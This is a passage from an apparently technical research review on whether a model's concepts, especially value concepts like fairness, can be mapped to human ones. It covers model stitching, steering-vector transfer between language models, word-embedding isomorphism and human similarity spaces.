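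For value concepts, the human explanation may be the more encouraging one. Many philosophers deny that words like "good" and "ought" describe anything in the world, so convergence on reality might not bring models closer to human values. The same doubt applies to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different minds will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is organised. But if models pick up the structure of human experience from human text, a model trained on enough human writing about fairness has a good chance of representing it roughly as people do. This reason for optimism would weaken for models that learn more from other sources, such as trial and error in simulated environments that contain no writing about fairness.

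## What does it show if one model can run on another's representations?

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations, whereas a similarity score only compares how the two networks arrange the same inputs. Researchers join the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a small trainable layer, then measure how well the combination performs B's task. B's late layers can work almost as well on A's vectors as on B's own even when the two networks represent very different things, so a successful stitch doesn't show that they represent the same things.

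### Joining two networks

Write $A_{\le i}$ for the layers of A up to layer $i$, and $B_{>j}$ for the layers of B after layer $j$. The stitch $s$ converts A's vectors into vectors that B's late layers can take as input. Training adjusts only $s$, while A and B stay frozen. The stitching penalty is the extra error that remains with the best stitch:

$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s}\ \text{error}\big(B_{>j}\circ s\circ A_{\le i}\big)-\text{error}(B).$$

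If B misclassifies 7 per cent of images by itself and the stitched network misclassifies 9 per cent, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The stitch is normally an affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a fixed shift), because a more powerful stitch might learn to do the task itself, and its success would then not be evidence about A.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. They found that early layers from a network trained to recognise places could feed into the image classifier AlexNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used the method in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) to test the idea that all successful networks are alike inside. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points at any layer when they stitched networks with the same design but different random starts, and at most 5 points when they stitched a network trained on labelled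 photographs to networks that had learned their features without labels. The penalty was high when A was an untrained network, particularly at later layers, so the stitch wasn't doing the task itself.

For one pair of networks, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. One difference is that CKA depends on everything in the vectors, useful or not. Appending 1,000 random numbers to each of A's vectors would lower CKA, but a stitch could discard them.

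Stitching can also give different results in each direction. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. A good stitch from network A to network B is therefore evidence only that A's vectors contain what B's late layers need. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as functionally similar only if stitching also works from B to A.

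### How a stitch can succeed for the wrong reason

Training a stitch on B's task rewards any vector that makes B's late layers give the right answer, even if B's own early layers would never produce it. Suppose B judges whether decisions are fair. Its early layers place fair decisions at (1, 2) and unfair ones at (−1, 2), and its late layers answer "fair" whenever the first number is positive. Network A represents only the setting, as 1 for an office and −1 for a family. In the training cases, every office decision happens to be fair and every family decision unfair.

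The stitch $s(a)=(10a,\,0)$ then produces the right answer every time, even though B's late layers never receive vectors like $(10,\,0)$ in normal operation and A has no information about fairness.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compares task-trained stitching with direct matching, which uses least squares to fit a stitch from A's vectors to B's own vectors for the same inputs, without using B's answers. In the example, direct matching gives $s(a)=(a,\,2)$, which reproduces B's own vectors exactly and so removes the first fault.

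In experiments with three image classifiers, task-trained stitches recovered most of B's accuracy, and at least 80 per cent of it even at the worst layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several. One innocent explanation for this gap is that least squares fits every part of the vector, including parts that hardly affect B's answer. But task-trained stitches might also be exploiting B's late layers.

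In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched every ordered pair (A, B) of 16 small image classifiers, joining layers at both matching and different depths. Each layer of A fitted nearly every layer of B at the same relative depth or earlier, not just the one or two layers they had expected. This was surprising because late layers are supposed to have lost much of the detail in an image. The networks may keep more detail than people assume, or the stitch may need to pass on only the image's class. The team suspected that the stitches were "hacking" B with unnatural vectors, but measuring how far these vectors were from B's own didn't show whether they were.

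Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, obtained clearer evidence. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers, two common designs for image classifiers, and tested whether each method could pick out the right layer. Within a single network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks of the same design, it should be most similar to the layer in the same position. The table gives the percentage of layers that each method identified correctly:

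| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained stitch | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

When similarity was measured by task-trained stitching, three quarters of the transformer layers scored as more similar to some other layer than to themselves. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to distinguish B's normal vectors from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the task-trained stitch's vectors from normal ones. This happened even with some stitches that joined a layer to itself, where training started from a perfect solution (leaving the vector unchanged) and moved away from it. With direct matching, the stitched model's accuracy was high only when the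 vectors looked normal.

### When the information is different

Direct matching doesn't remove the second fault in the example. The stitch $s(a)=(a,\,2)$ gives B normal vectors, but A still represents only the setting, so the stitched network will classify every office decision as fair.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, created a similar situation with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the data used to train and test the stitch, each digit always appeared on the same colour. One network had learned to classify by colour and another by shape. Stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy than the shape network alone.

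The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so the team removed the shapes. They trained A on plain patches of colour and B on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitch on the colour patches, which contained no digits. It was 100 per cent accurate, compared with B's 99 per cent on real digits. They also replaced A with random vectors scattered around one centre for each class. When they stitched these vectors into the middle or late layers of a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object, it was 97 to 100 per cent accurate, compared with 76 per cent on real photographs.

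These stitches only had to send each cluster of vectors to a place where B's late layers give the required label. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) similarly notes that a stitch can succeed by producing a small set of sufficient vectors, without reproducing the natural variation in B's representations. A stitch can even learn a systematically wrong translation. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself using labels that were off by one, so a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially at later layers.

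The team acknowledges that the experiments without digits go beyond ordinary stitching, because the stitch learns a different task from B's. But the experiments still show that one can't tell from accuracy alone whether two networks use the same information. Failure is also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider it good evidence that two representations differ, since even a stitch that was free to use abnormal vectors didn't work. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a good stitch.

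One remedy is to look for different inputs that A represents identically. In the example, A gives a fair and an unfair office decision the same value, 1, while B places them at (1, 2) and (−1, 2). No stitch can map 1 to both points, so a single such pair would expose the difference. Ordinary training data may not contain one, so Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, make them artificially. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's early layers produce almost the same vector as they do for a real photograph. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, using B's response to each image as the target, and test it on ordinary photographs. If A and B ignore the same differences between images, this training should have little effect on how well the stitched network agrees with B. Otherwise,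 they should agree less.

This reduced the misleading successes that Smith and colleagues had reported. It also showed that ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading images are less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested. As a compromise between the two ways of training a stitch, the same team proposes matching B's activity at the stitched layer and every later layer except the last. So far they have tested these ideas only on image classifiers. Finding such inputs for a language model would probably be harder, because words can't be changed gradually the way pixels can.

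### Moving concept directions between language models

Work on language models mostly avoids the first fault. Researchers usually fit the map by direct matching on general text, then use it to carry over a concept direction that played no part in the fitting. If difference in means gives the direction $u=\bar h_+-\bar h_-$, an affine map $T(h)=Ph+b$ carries it over as

$$T(\bar h_+)-T(\bar h_-)=P\bar h_++b-P\bar h_--b=Pu .$$

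The shift $b$ cancels, leaving only the matrix.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between smaller and larger models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They first checked how well each stitched model predicted text by measuring its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. When GPT-2 small fed into GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. When the Gemma model with 2 billion parameters fed into the one with 9 billion, the loss rose from the larger model's 2.36 to 3.28, which means the stitched model typically gave the correct token about 40% of the probability that the larger model gave it.

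Concept directions often transferred better than one might expect from those losses. Probes are simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activity. On average over eight datasets, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model worked about as well on the larger model's converted activity as probes trained on the larger model itself. Vectors that change the language of a model's replies gave the all-or-nothing results described earlier, and transfer tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

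SAEs transferred less well. A transferred SAE reconstructed the larger model's activity less accurately than one trained on that model, though using it as a starting point cut the compute needed to train a new one by 30 to 50 per cent. The transferred SAE was less accurate partly because a map from a smaller space can't reach every direction in a larger one. The smaller Gemma model's vectors have 2,304 numbers and the larger one's have 3,584, so the map misses at least 1,280 dimensions.

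Chen and colleagues also compared how well different kinds of SAE feature transfer. They had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, turning "I bought apples, bananas, and pears", for example, into a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. Features that were active in every version counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, usually transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Value concepts are semantic, so a good average result is weak evidence that any particular one transfers well.

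Two other studies looked at representations more closely related to values. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models using the vectors each model uses to score possible next tokens. They then used the map to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These vectors targeted behaviours such as sycophancy, preferring immediate rewards, and accepting changes to the model's own goals. In most cases, they changed the larger model's answers to two-choice questions in much the same way as vectors found in that model.

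Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted maps between the two Gemma models on activity from ten million tokens of text. On most of a set of multiple-choice tasks, steering the larger model with a vector from the smaller one had similar effects to steering it with its own vector. A vector that affects how readily a model refuses requests also transferred well in both directions. Lee and colleagues had found that the token vectors of the Gemma 2 models were unusually dissimilar, so a map fitted on activity can work even when the models' token vectors differ.

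Even if a steering vector changed behaviour in exactly the same way in both models, they might not share the concept, because a vector can work simply by making certain words more likely. Lee and colleagues looked up the tokens nearest to a transferred vector for preferring immediate rewards, and found "simpler" and "immediate" among them. Adding such a vector can raise the probability of those words directly.

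All three studies also stayed within model families, where the models use the same tokens, probably learned from similar text, and are much more alike than a language model and a person. Bello and colleagues say that transfer between families, or between models of very different sizes, is an open question, and they mention a concurrent study in which affine maps gave mixed or negative results.

### Translating vectors without matching concepts

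A map can translate whole vectors accurately and still fail to match the concepts within them. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate these two kinds of success. Suppose an input has the vector $x_1$ in one model and $x_2$ in another, and each model has its own SAE. The encoder $E$ turns a vector into a list of active features, and the decoder $D$ turns the list back into a vector. The two properties are

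$$\text{translation: } D_2(E_1(x_1))\approx x_2,\qquad \text{concept consistency: } E_1(x_1)\approx E_2(x_2).$$

Translation tests whether the first model's features can rebuild the second model's vector, while concept consistency tests whether the two models have the same features active. Success on one would guarantee success on the other if both SAEs reconstructed their own vectors perfectly and no two lists of active features decoded to the same vector. But SAEs have more features than their vectors have dimensions, so different lists can decode to the same vector. If "kind" decodes to (1, 0), "honest" to (0, 1) and "trustworthy" to (1, 1), then "kind" and "honest" together decode to the same vector as "trustworthy" alone. One SAE could represent a character with "kind" and "honest" and the other with "trustworthy", and the translation would be perfect even though the two lists had no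 feature in common.

The team trained SAEs on pairs of vision models and scored both properties, partly by changing features in one model and checking the effect in the other. All the SAEs learned to reconstruct their own model's vectors. The rows of the table differ in what else the training rewarded:

| Additional training objective | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
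| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Both, without matched images | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, with 1 in 100 images matched | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Training for either property did little to improve the other. Without matched images, the researchers could only make the overall distributions of vectors and features similar, and this produced no useful match. Rewarding a successful round trip between the models, a technique vec2vec also uses, didn't produce one either. A few known matches made a large difference, as they did in the ABSURDIST simulations. Matching just 1 per cent of the images worked as well as matching all of them, or better.

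### What changes when one side is a person

Nobody can feed a vector into a person's mind, so a person can't take the place of B, the receiving model. A space built from human similarity judgements can't take its place either, because it has no later layers to process the points in it. Researchers can map a model's representation to a point in that space, but someone has to turn the point into words or pictures before a person can respond to it. In the other direction, researchers can map a human concept into a model and add the resulting vector to its activity, so they can run at most half of the two-way test.

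Lee and colleagues made vectors easier for people to understand by looking up the nearest words. Dhimoila and colleagues used pictures. They showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then asked which of two other sets of images came from the matching feature in a second model. The odds of a correct answer were 2.75 times as high for features with good matching scores as for features from SAEs not trained to match. If people were only guessing for the latter, they would have been right about 73 per cent of the time for the well-matched features. This is evidence that the matching score reflects something people can recognise. But the participants were judging pictures, and a feature's strongest examples may give little idea of how it responds to borderline cases.

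Translating a concept into words can succeed for the wrong reason, just as stitching two models together can. Suppose researchers test a translation by giving people the word "fairness" and asking them to predict a model's verdicts. If the model responds only to whether a decision happens in an office, and all the fair decisions in the test happen in offices while the unfair ones happen elsewhere, people will apply their own concept of fairness and still predict every verdict correctly.

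The search for inputs that A can't tell apart could help here, because people can judge inputs without receiving vectors. Researchers could look for two realistic cases that a model represents almost identically at some layer, then ask people whether each is fair. If people consistently call one fair and the other unfair, the model's representation at that layer is missing something the human concept depends on.

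## What goes wrong when two spaces do not have the same structure?

A rotation can map one space onto another only if their points are arranged in nearly the same way. If people and a model arrange their concepts differently, an alignment method will still produce a map, but some of its translations will be wrong, however good the matched examples are. Most of the evidence comes from word translation, because researchers can check the results against a dictionary.

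### Measuring the difference

Two spaces are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their points keeps every distance the same. Separately trained spaces rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers treat isomorphism as a matter of degree.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested a weaker requirement. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours in its own language and checked whether the resulting graphs for two languages had the same pattern of links. The patterns differed for ten common English nouns and their German translations. They also differed for nine out of ten random samples of English nouns and their Spanish translations, although Spanish is one of the easiest languages to map to English.

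That test is very strict, since a tiny movement can change which word is nearest. The team therefore designed a graded measure. Suppose that in a model's space the links between four concepts form a chain: equality, fairness, desert, punishment. In the human space, fairness has a link to each of the other three. Write $A$ for the table with a 1 wherever two concepts share a link, and $D$ for the table with each concept's number of links on its diagonal. The Laplacian of a graph is $L=D-A$, which gives

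$$L_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0\\0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&3&-1&-1\\0&-1&1&0\\0&-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of a Laplacian are numbers that depend on the pattern of links but not on the order in which we list the concepts. Here they are 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0 for the chain, and 4, 1, 1 and 0 for the human graph. We count how many of the largest eigenvalues it takes to reach 90 per cent of each total, which is two for the chain and three for the human graph. We then keep the smaller count, $k=2$, and add up the squared differences:

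$$\Delta=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\lambda_{1i}-\lambda_{2i})^2=(3.41-4)^2+(2-1)^2=1.34 .$$

A higher $\Delta$ means the graphs are less alike. Isomorphic graphs always score 0, but some pairs that aren't isomorphic also score 0.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, used two further measures. Gromov-Hausdorff distance measures the worst-case mismatch, which is the largest distance from any point to its nearest point in the other space after rotating one space onto the other as well as possible. Relational similarity takes known translation pairs, lists the similarities between the words within each language, and correlates the two lists, much as RSA does. Relational similarity can't detect a missing concept because the lists leave out words without a translation, though a single such word could determine the Gromov-Hausdorff distance.

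### Where word translation breaks down

Søgaard and colleagues tested the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues, which needs no dictionary, on languages that the original experiments had left out. They compared it with a map fitted by Procrustes to words that have the same spelling in both languages. The table shows the percentage of test words that each method translated correctly:

| Languages | Eigenvalue difference Δ | Without matched words | With identically spelled words |
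|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6 | 24.4 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1 | 28.0 |

Unpaired translation got worse as the eigenvalue difference grew. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.89, but it was based on only eight language pairs. Finnish still scored zero with embeddings trained on 1.7 billion words.

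The last column helps to separate failures of the search from differences in structure between the spaces. For English and Greek, a usable rotation existed, since identically spelled words were enough to find it. The adversarial search usually missed it, though about one run in ten did much better. For English and Finnish, even the map fitted with identically spelled words was right only 28 per cent of the time. Differences in structure probably explain at least part of that shortfall, though the matched words may also have been fewer or less reliable.

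The more stable method of Artetxe and colleagues worked for Finnish. But *LNMAP* (Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty, 2020) cites a later comparison in which the method scored at or near zero for 87 of 210 language pairs. No pair failed with a dictionary of 500 to 1,000 words.

Differences in training text, as well as differences between languages, caused failures. Søgaard and colleagues trained English and Spanish embeddings on equal amounts of text from parliamentary debates, Wikipedia or medical documents. Unpaired translation worked when both embeddings were trained on the same kind of text, but its accuracy was close to zero when they weren't.

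The training algorithm mattered just as much. Skip-gram learns to predict the words around a given word, while CBOW learns to predict a word from those around it. Switching only the Spanish embeddings from skip-gram to CBOW reduced accuracy from 81.9 per cent to zero. The new embeddings captured similarity between Spanish words about as well as the old ones, so both spaces were still sound, but their structures no longer matched. A language model and a summary of people's judgements differ far more than these two spaces do, both in their data and in how they are made.

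### Different concepts or poor data?

Vulić and colleagues suspected that too little training data caused many failures. As a control, they mapped English embeddings onto other English embeddings, so both spaces contained the same concepts. Frequent words all matched correctly only when each space was trained on at least a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million. Most languages with small Wikipedias have less text than that.

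They also cut the Spanish training text to the size of the Quechua Wikipedia. The score for mapping English to Spanish (the average of 1 divided by the correct word's rank) fell from 0.572 to 0.037, slightly below Quechua's 0.054.

For Basque, they removed possible causes one at a time. The gap between Spanish and Basque was 0.291 with the full Wikipedias, 0.243 with samples matched for size and topic, and 0.129 after they also replaced every word with its dictionary form to reduce differences in grammar. However, this last step narrowed the gap mostly by lowering the Spanish score, which fell from 0.663 to 0.533, while Basque fell from 0.420 to 0.404. The same controls reduced the gap between Bengali and Tamil only from 0.152 to 0.121. Lack of data therefore explains a lot, but some of the difference between languages remains.

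Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, while human similarity judgements are expensive to collect, so if either space has too little data, it is likely to be the human one. A value concept in the model could therefore appear to have no human counterpart only because the researchers asked people too few questions about it.

One way to get more similar spaces is to train them together. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, did this with texts and their translations, training each word to predict the words around it and the words around its translation. They compared the result with embeddings trained separately on the same texts and mapped afterwards:

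| Language paired with English | Δ, trained together | Δ, mapped afterwards | Accuracy, trained together | Accuracy, mapped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 28.9 | 115.9 | 68.3 | 34.8 |
| Spanish | 31.2 | 47.8 | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| German | 32.8 | 39.4 | 70.4 | 66.4 |
| Italian | 26.5 | 43.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 |

These values of Δ aren't comparable with the earlier ones, which came from much smaller graphs. Joint training helped most with Finnish, so the differences between Finnish and English don't make good translation impossible. But joint training had an advantage in this comparison, because it used the word-by-word links between the translated texts and the mapping method didn't.

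Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, needed no translated texts. They trained embeddings for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil while keeping an English space fixed, and added a penalty for differing from it:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\beta)\,\mathcal L_{\text{skip-gram}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{iso}} .$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much the likeness to English counts. One version of the penalty uses no known translations. It lists the similarities among the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, sorts both lists and rewards a high correlation between them. Ordinary unpaired mapping translated nothing correctly when one side used news text, the other used web text and the training programs differed slightly. The penalty raised accuracy to 13.5 per cent for Bengali, 13.1 for Ukrainian and 6.8 for Tamil. These results were at least as good as those from ordinary training with matching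 text and programs.

Their results also cast doubt on the measures of isomorphism. Across training runs for the same language, the correlation between relational similarity and accuracy was −0.54 for Ukrainian and Tamil and −0.03 for Bengali, when it should have been positive. The measures may distinguish an easy language pair from a very hard one, but they do not reliably show which of two similar maps is better.

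Neither approach helps much in discovering what a model already values, because researchers can't retrain people and retraining the model would change its concepts. Marchisio and colleagues didn't test whether the penalty made the Bengali embeddings worse at representing Bengali. Likewise, a model trained to match a human space could lose a distinction it used to make, and that loss might improve every measure of isomorphism.

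### Missing, split, merged and rearranged concepts

An overall score doesn't show what kind of mismatch is responsible. The simplest mismatch is a concept that one side lacks. *Beyond English*, a review of methods for analysing text across languages, gives the Russian "toska" and the Portuguese "saudade" as examples of words that are hard to express in other languages. A map would send "saudade" to an English vector, perhaps near "longing" or "nostalgia". Those words may be good enough for a dictionary, but a researcher trying to learn exactly what a model was aiming at would also need to know what they leave out.

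One side can also split what the other treats as a single concept. Suppose a model places equality, the idea that everyone should get the same, at (0, 1). It places proportionality, the idea that people should get what their contribution earns, at (1, 0). People use the word "fairness" for both. A researcher who matches human fairness to both model concepts and fits a map by least squares is looking for the point $p$ that minimises

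$$\lVert p-(0,1)\rVert^2+\lVert p-(1,0)\rVert^2 .$$

The answer is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from each concept. Suppose two people have £100 to share and one of them did three quarters of the work. An equal split gives them £50 each, and a split proportional to their work gives them £75 and £25. A system aiming halfway between the two might pay £62.50 and £37.50, which is neither equal nor proportional to their work.

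An uneven set of examples hides the problem. If nine in ten matched examples pair fairness with proportionality, the best point is (0.9, 0.1), only 0.14 from proportionality. The match then looks good, even though the point barely reflects the other meaning people give to fairness.

In the other direction, from the model to the human space, the residual may not show the mistake at all. An unconstrained map can send both equality and proportionality exactly to fairness, with a residual of 0, by erasing the direction that separates them. A rotation would keep them 1.41 apart, so at least one would miss fairness and the residual would be above 0. Anyone using an unconstrained map should therefore fit it in both directions.

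Two human concepts can also correspond to one model concept. People distinguish what is legal from what is right, but a model might have one direction for both. A map from the human space to the model's could then fit perfectly, but a map back would put the model's concept somewhere between legal and right. A better map can't recover the distinction if the model doesn't make it.

Human languages contain many examples of merging. Vulić and colleagues mention the Spanish "dedo", which covers both fingers and toes, though they consider such mismatches relatively rare. But using one word doesn't show that people have only one concept. *From Text to Thought* notes that Russian uses "ruka" for both arm and hand, but Russian speakers can tell them apart. To find out whether people distinguish equality from proportionality, researchers would have to ask them about cases where the two conflict.

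Finally, two spaces can have the same neighbourhoods in a different arrangement. Suppose a model has fair at (0, 0), equal at (0, 1), sacred at (5, 0) and pure at (5, 1). The human space has fair and equal in the same places, but sacred is at (2, 0) and pure is at (2, 1). Every concept has the same nearest neighbour in both spaces, so the eigenvalue difference is 0 if we link only nearest neighbours. Yet even after the best shift and rotation, each concept's positions in the two spaces are 1.5 apart, because people connect fairness and sacredness more closely than the model does. Shrinking the model's space along the first axis would fix this example, but it wouldn't work if many groups of concepts had moved in different ways.

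### How much meanings vary between human languages

That kind of rearrangement seems to be common between human languages. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared 35 languages using Wikipedia articles and, separately, 38,500 English essays by native speakers of those languages. For each pair of languages, they measured how well the distances between words agreed. Agreement was higher for words within a cluster, such as foods or body parts, than for words in different clusters. With ten clusters, the correlation was about 0.06 higher within clusters for the essays and 0.04 higher for Wikipedia, and the difference grew with the number of clusters. Bad translation alone can't explain the difference, since all the essays were in English.

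Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models group concepts into similar broad categories, but often differ in which concepts are nearest neighbours within them. A researcher looking for the human counterpart of a model's concept should therefore compare both the concept's close neighbours and its relations to distant concepts.

Lewis and colleagues also sorted words into ten groups by how concrete people judged them to be. The more concrete a group was, the more languages agreed about it, with a correlation of about 0.8. This suggests that "food" translates more faithfully than "injustice", one of their examples of an abstract idea. But the correlation is between group averages, so it is weak evidence about any particular word.

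Another large study found no such pattern. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by looking at each word's similarity to its 100 closest neighbours. They found no significant relationship between concreteness and agreement. Number words, words for time and words for close relatives agreed best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "feather" only 0.12. (English words scored 0.53 on average when the team compared embeddings from two different collections of English text, so even 0.37 is fairly good.)

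Lewis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their larger sample of words and their use of relations across the whole vocabulary. Both results could be right, since nearby and distant relations can vary in different ways. Thompson and colleagues suggest that words for numbers and relatives agree well because a few strong rules organise them. For example, "mother" and "daughter" differ by generation, and "son" and "daughter" differ by sex. If that explanation is correct, abstractness alone doesn't make a value concept hard to translate. But fairness, loyalty and desert have no equally tidy set of rules.

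How well languages agree also depends on what researchers compare each word with. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) described words in 53 languages by their closeness to 13 kinds of experience studied in brain research, including colour, taste, emotion and social life. Average agreement between languages was 0.63 on a rescaled correlation, compared with 0.42 when each word was compared with the whole vocabulary and 0.33 when it was compared with only its nearest neighbours. The 13 dimensions also did better than 99.5 per cent of random sets of the same size. With the right anchors, researchers might therefore find more common structure among values, but none of these 13 dimensions specifically concerned right and wrong.

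Emotion words are the closest well-studied comparison with value words. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) examined 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. They recorded which concepts shared a word, as grief and regret do in Persian and pity and love do in some other languages, and then grouped the most closely connected concepts in each language family. Average agreement between the families' groupings was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Anger, for example, was linked to envy in one family and to hate, badness and pride in another.

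Still, all the families separated emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body. Pleasantness was the most important factor in 13 of the 19 families that the team could analyse. This suggests the broad difference between good and bad might carry over between spaces even when finer distinctions don't. Researchers could then use a map to tell a model's approval from its disapproval, but not to tell whether it approved of mercy or of obedience.

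There is less evidence about moral words. *From Text to Thought* proposes applying the method of shared words to moral values. *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' English translations of sentences containing 20 Confucian concepts. Average similarities between the translations ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 and tended to be lower for more abstract concepts. But "ren" (benevolence), "yi" (righteousness) and "de" (virtue) were among the most consistent, partly because they have established English equivalents, according to the study. Models can learn the same conventional translation even if the Chinese and English concepts differ, so this is weak evidence that moral concepts match.

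### Bending the map

If no rotation fits, one remedy is a nonlinear map, which can bend the space. Mohiuddin and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn each language's embeddings into codes, then a small nonlinear network to translate between the two sets, with round-trip penalties like those of vec2vec. On ten mostly distant or poorly resourced languages, their method reached 43.4 per cent accuracy with a dictionary of 1,000 words, compared with 38.2 per cent for the best linear method with the same dictionary. With 5,000 words, the gap was smaller, at 46.9 against 45.8 per cent.

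For five languages with plenty of data, the fully nonlinear version scored 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for a version with linear autoencoders. The flexibility seems to help when the spaces really differ but hurt when they don't. It also makes matched examples more important, because the team found that training nonlinear maps without any was very unstable.

Another possibility is to use a separate map for each region. Mohiuddin and colleagues cite earlier arguments that word spaces correspond almost linearly in small areas but not as a whole, which fits the finding that meanings vary more between clusters than within them. In the example of fair, equal, sacred and pure, shifting each pair separately would give a perfect match. But every region needs its own matched examples, and people have the fewest undisputed examples for values. Separate maps also leave out how the regions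 relate to each other, so they would not capture that people connect fairness and sacredness more closely than the model does.

Partial matching lets a program leave some concepts unmatched, as ABSURDIST did with truffle and morel. Each unmatched concept must carry a penalty, or the program could avoid every error by matching nothing. Suppose the program can either match fairness at (0.5, 0.5) to equality, at a squared distance of 0.5, or leave it unmatched. It will make the match if the penalty is 0.6 but report that fairness has no counterpart if the penalty is 0.4, so the result depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. A program that can discard enough difficult concepts will find good agreement between almost any two spaces.

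Adding more anchors is safer, but it solves only some of the problems. The search for a map between English and Greek succeeded once it used identically spelled words as anchors. But a thousand more examples that pair "fairness" equally often with equality and proportionality would still put it at (0.5, 0.5). It would help to add examples where equal shares are fair and others where shares should reflect work, but to choose them, someone must already suspect that fairness has two meanings.

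A flexible map can also fit spaces that have nothing in common. Suppose researchers have 40 matched value concepts and the model's vectors contain 4,096 numbers. Unless some of the 40 vectors are linear combinations of others, an unconstrained linear map can fit every pair exactly. It could fit them just as well if the researchers had paired each value with its opposite. A nonlinear network can be even more flexible. A rotation is much less flexible because it can fit all 40 pairs only if the distances between concepts are already the same in both spaces, but it can still fit wrong pairs if the concepts are arranged symmetrically.

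Good results on the examples used for fitting are therefore almost no evidence that a flexible map has found real counterparts. Mohiuddin and colleagues scored their maps on words outside the dictionary, and a study of values would need to hold back some concepts in the same way. The researchers could also randomly shuffle the pairs and fit a second map to them. If the original map translated the held-back concepts no better than the second one, the researchers would have no reason to trust the original map's translation of fairness.

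## How can human concepts be turned into a space to compare with a model's?

Mapping a model's concepts to human ones requires a human representation space. No instrument can read this space directly from a person's head, so researchers approximate it using brain activity, the text people write, or people's judgements about which things are alike. Every approximation is incomplete, so a model's concept could seem to have no human counterpart only because that counterpart was left out.

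### Brain recordings

Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, compared people's judgements of how similar objects are with brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. People tended to call two objects similar if the objects produced similar activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that helps to recognise objects. But this activity didn't fully account for the judgements, so it isn't a complete record of how people organise objects.

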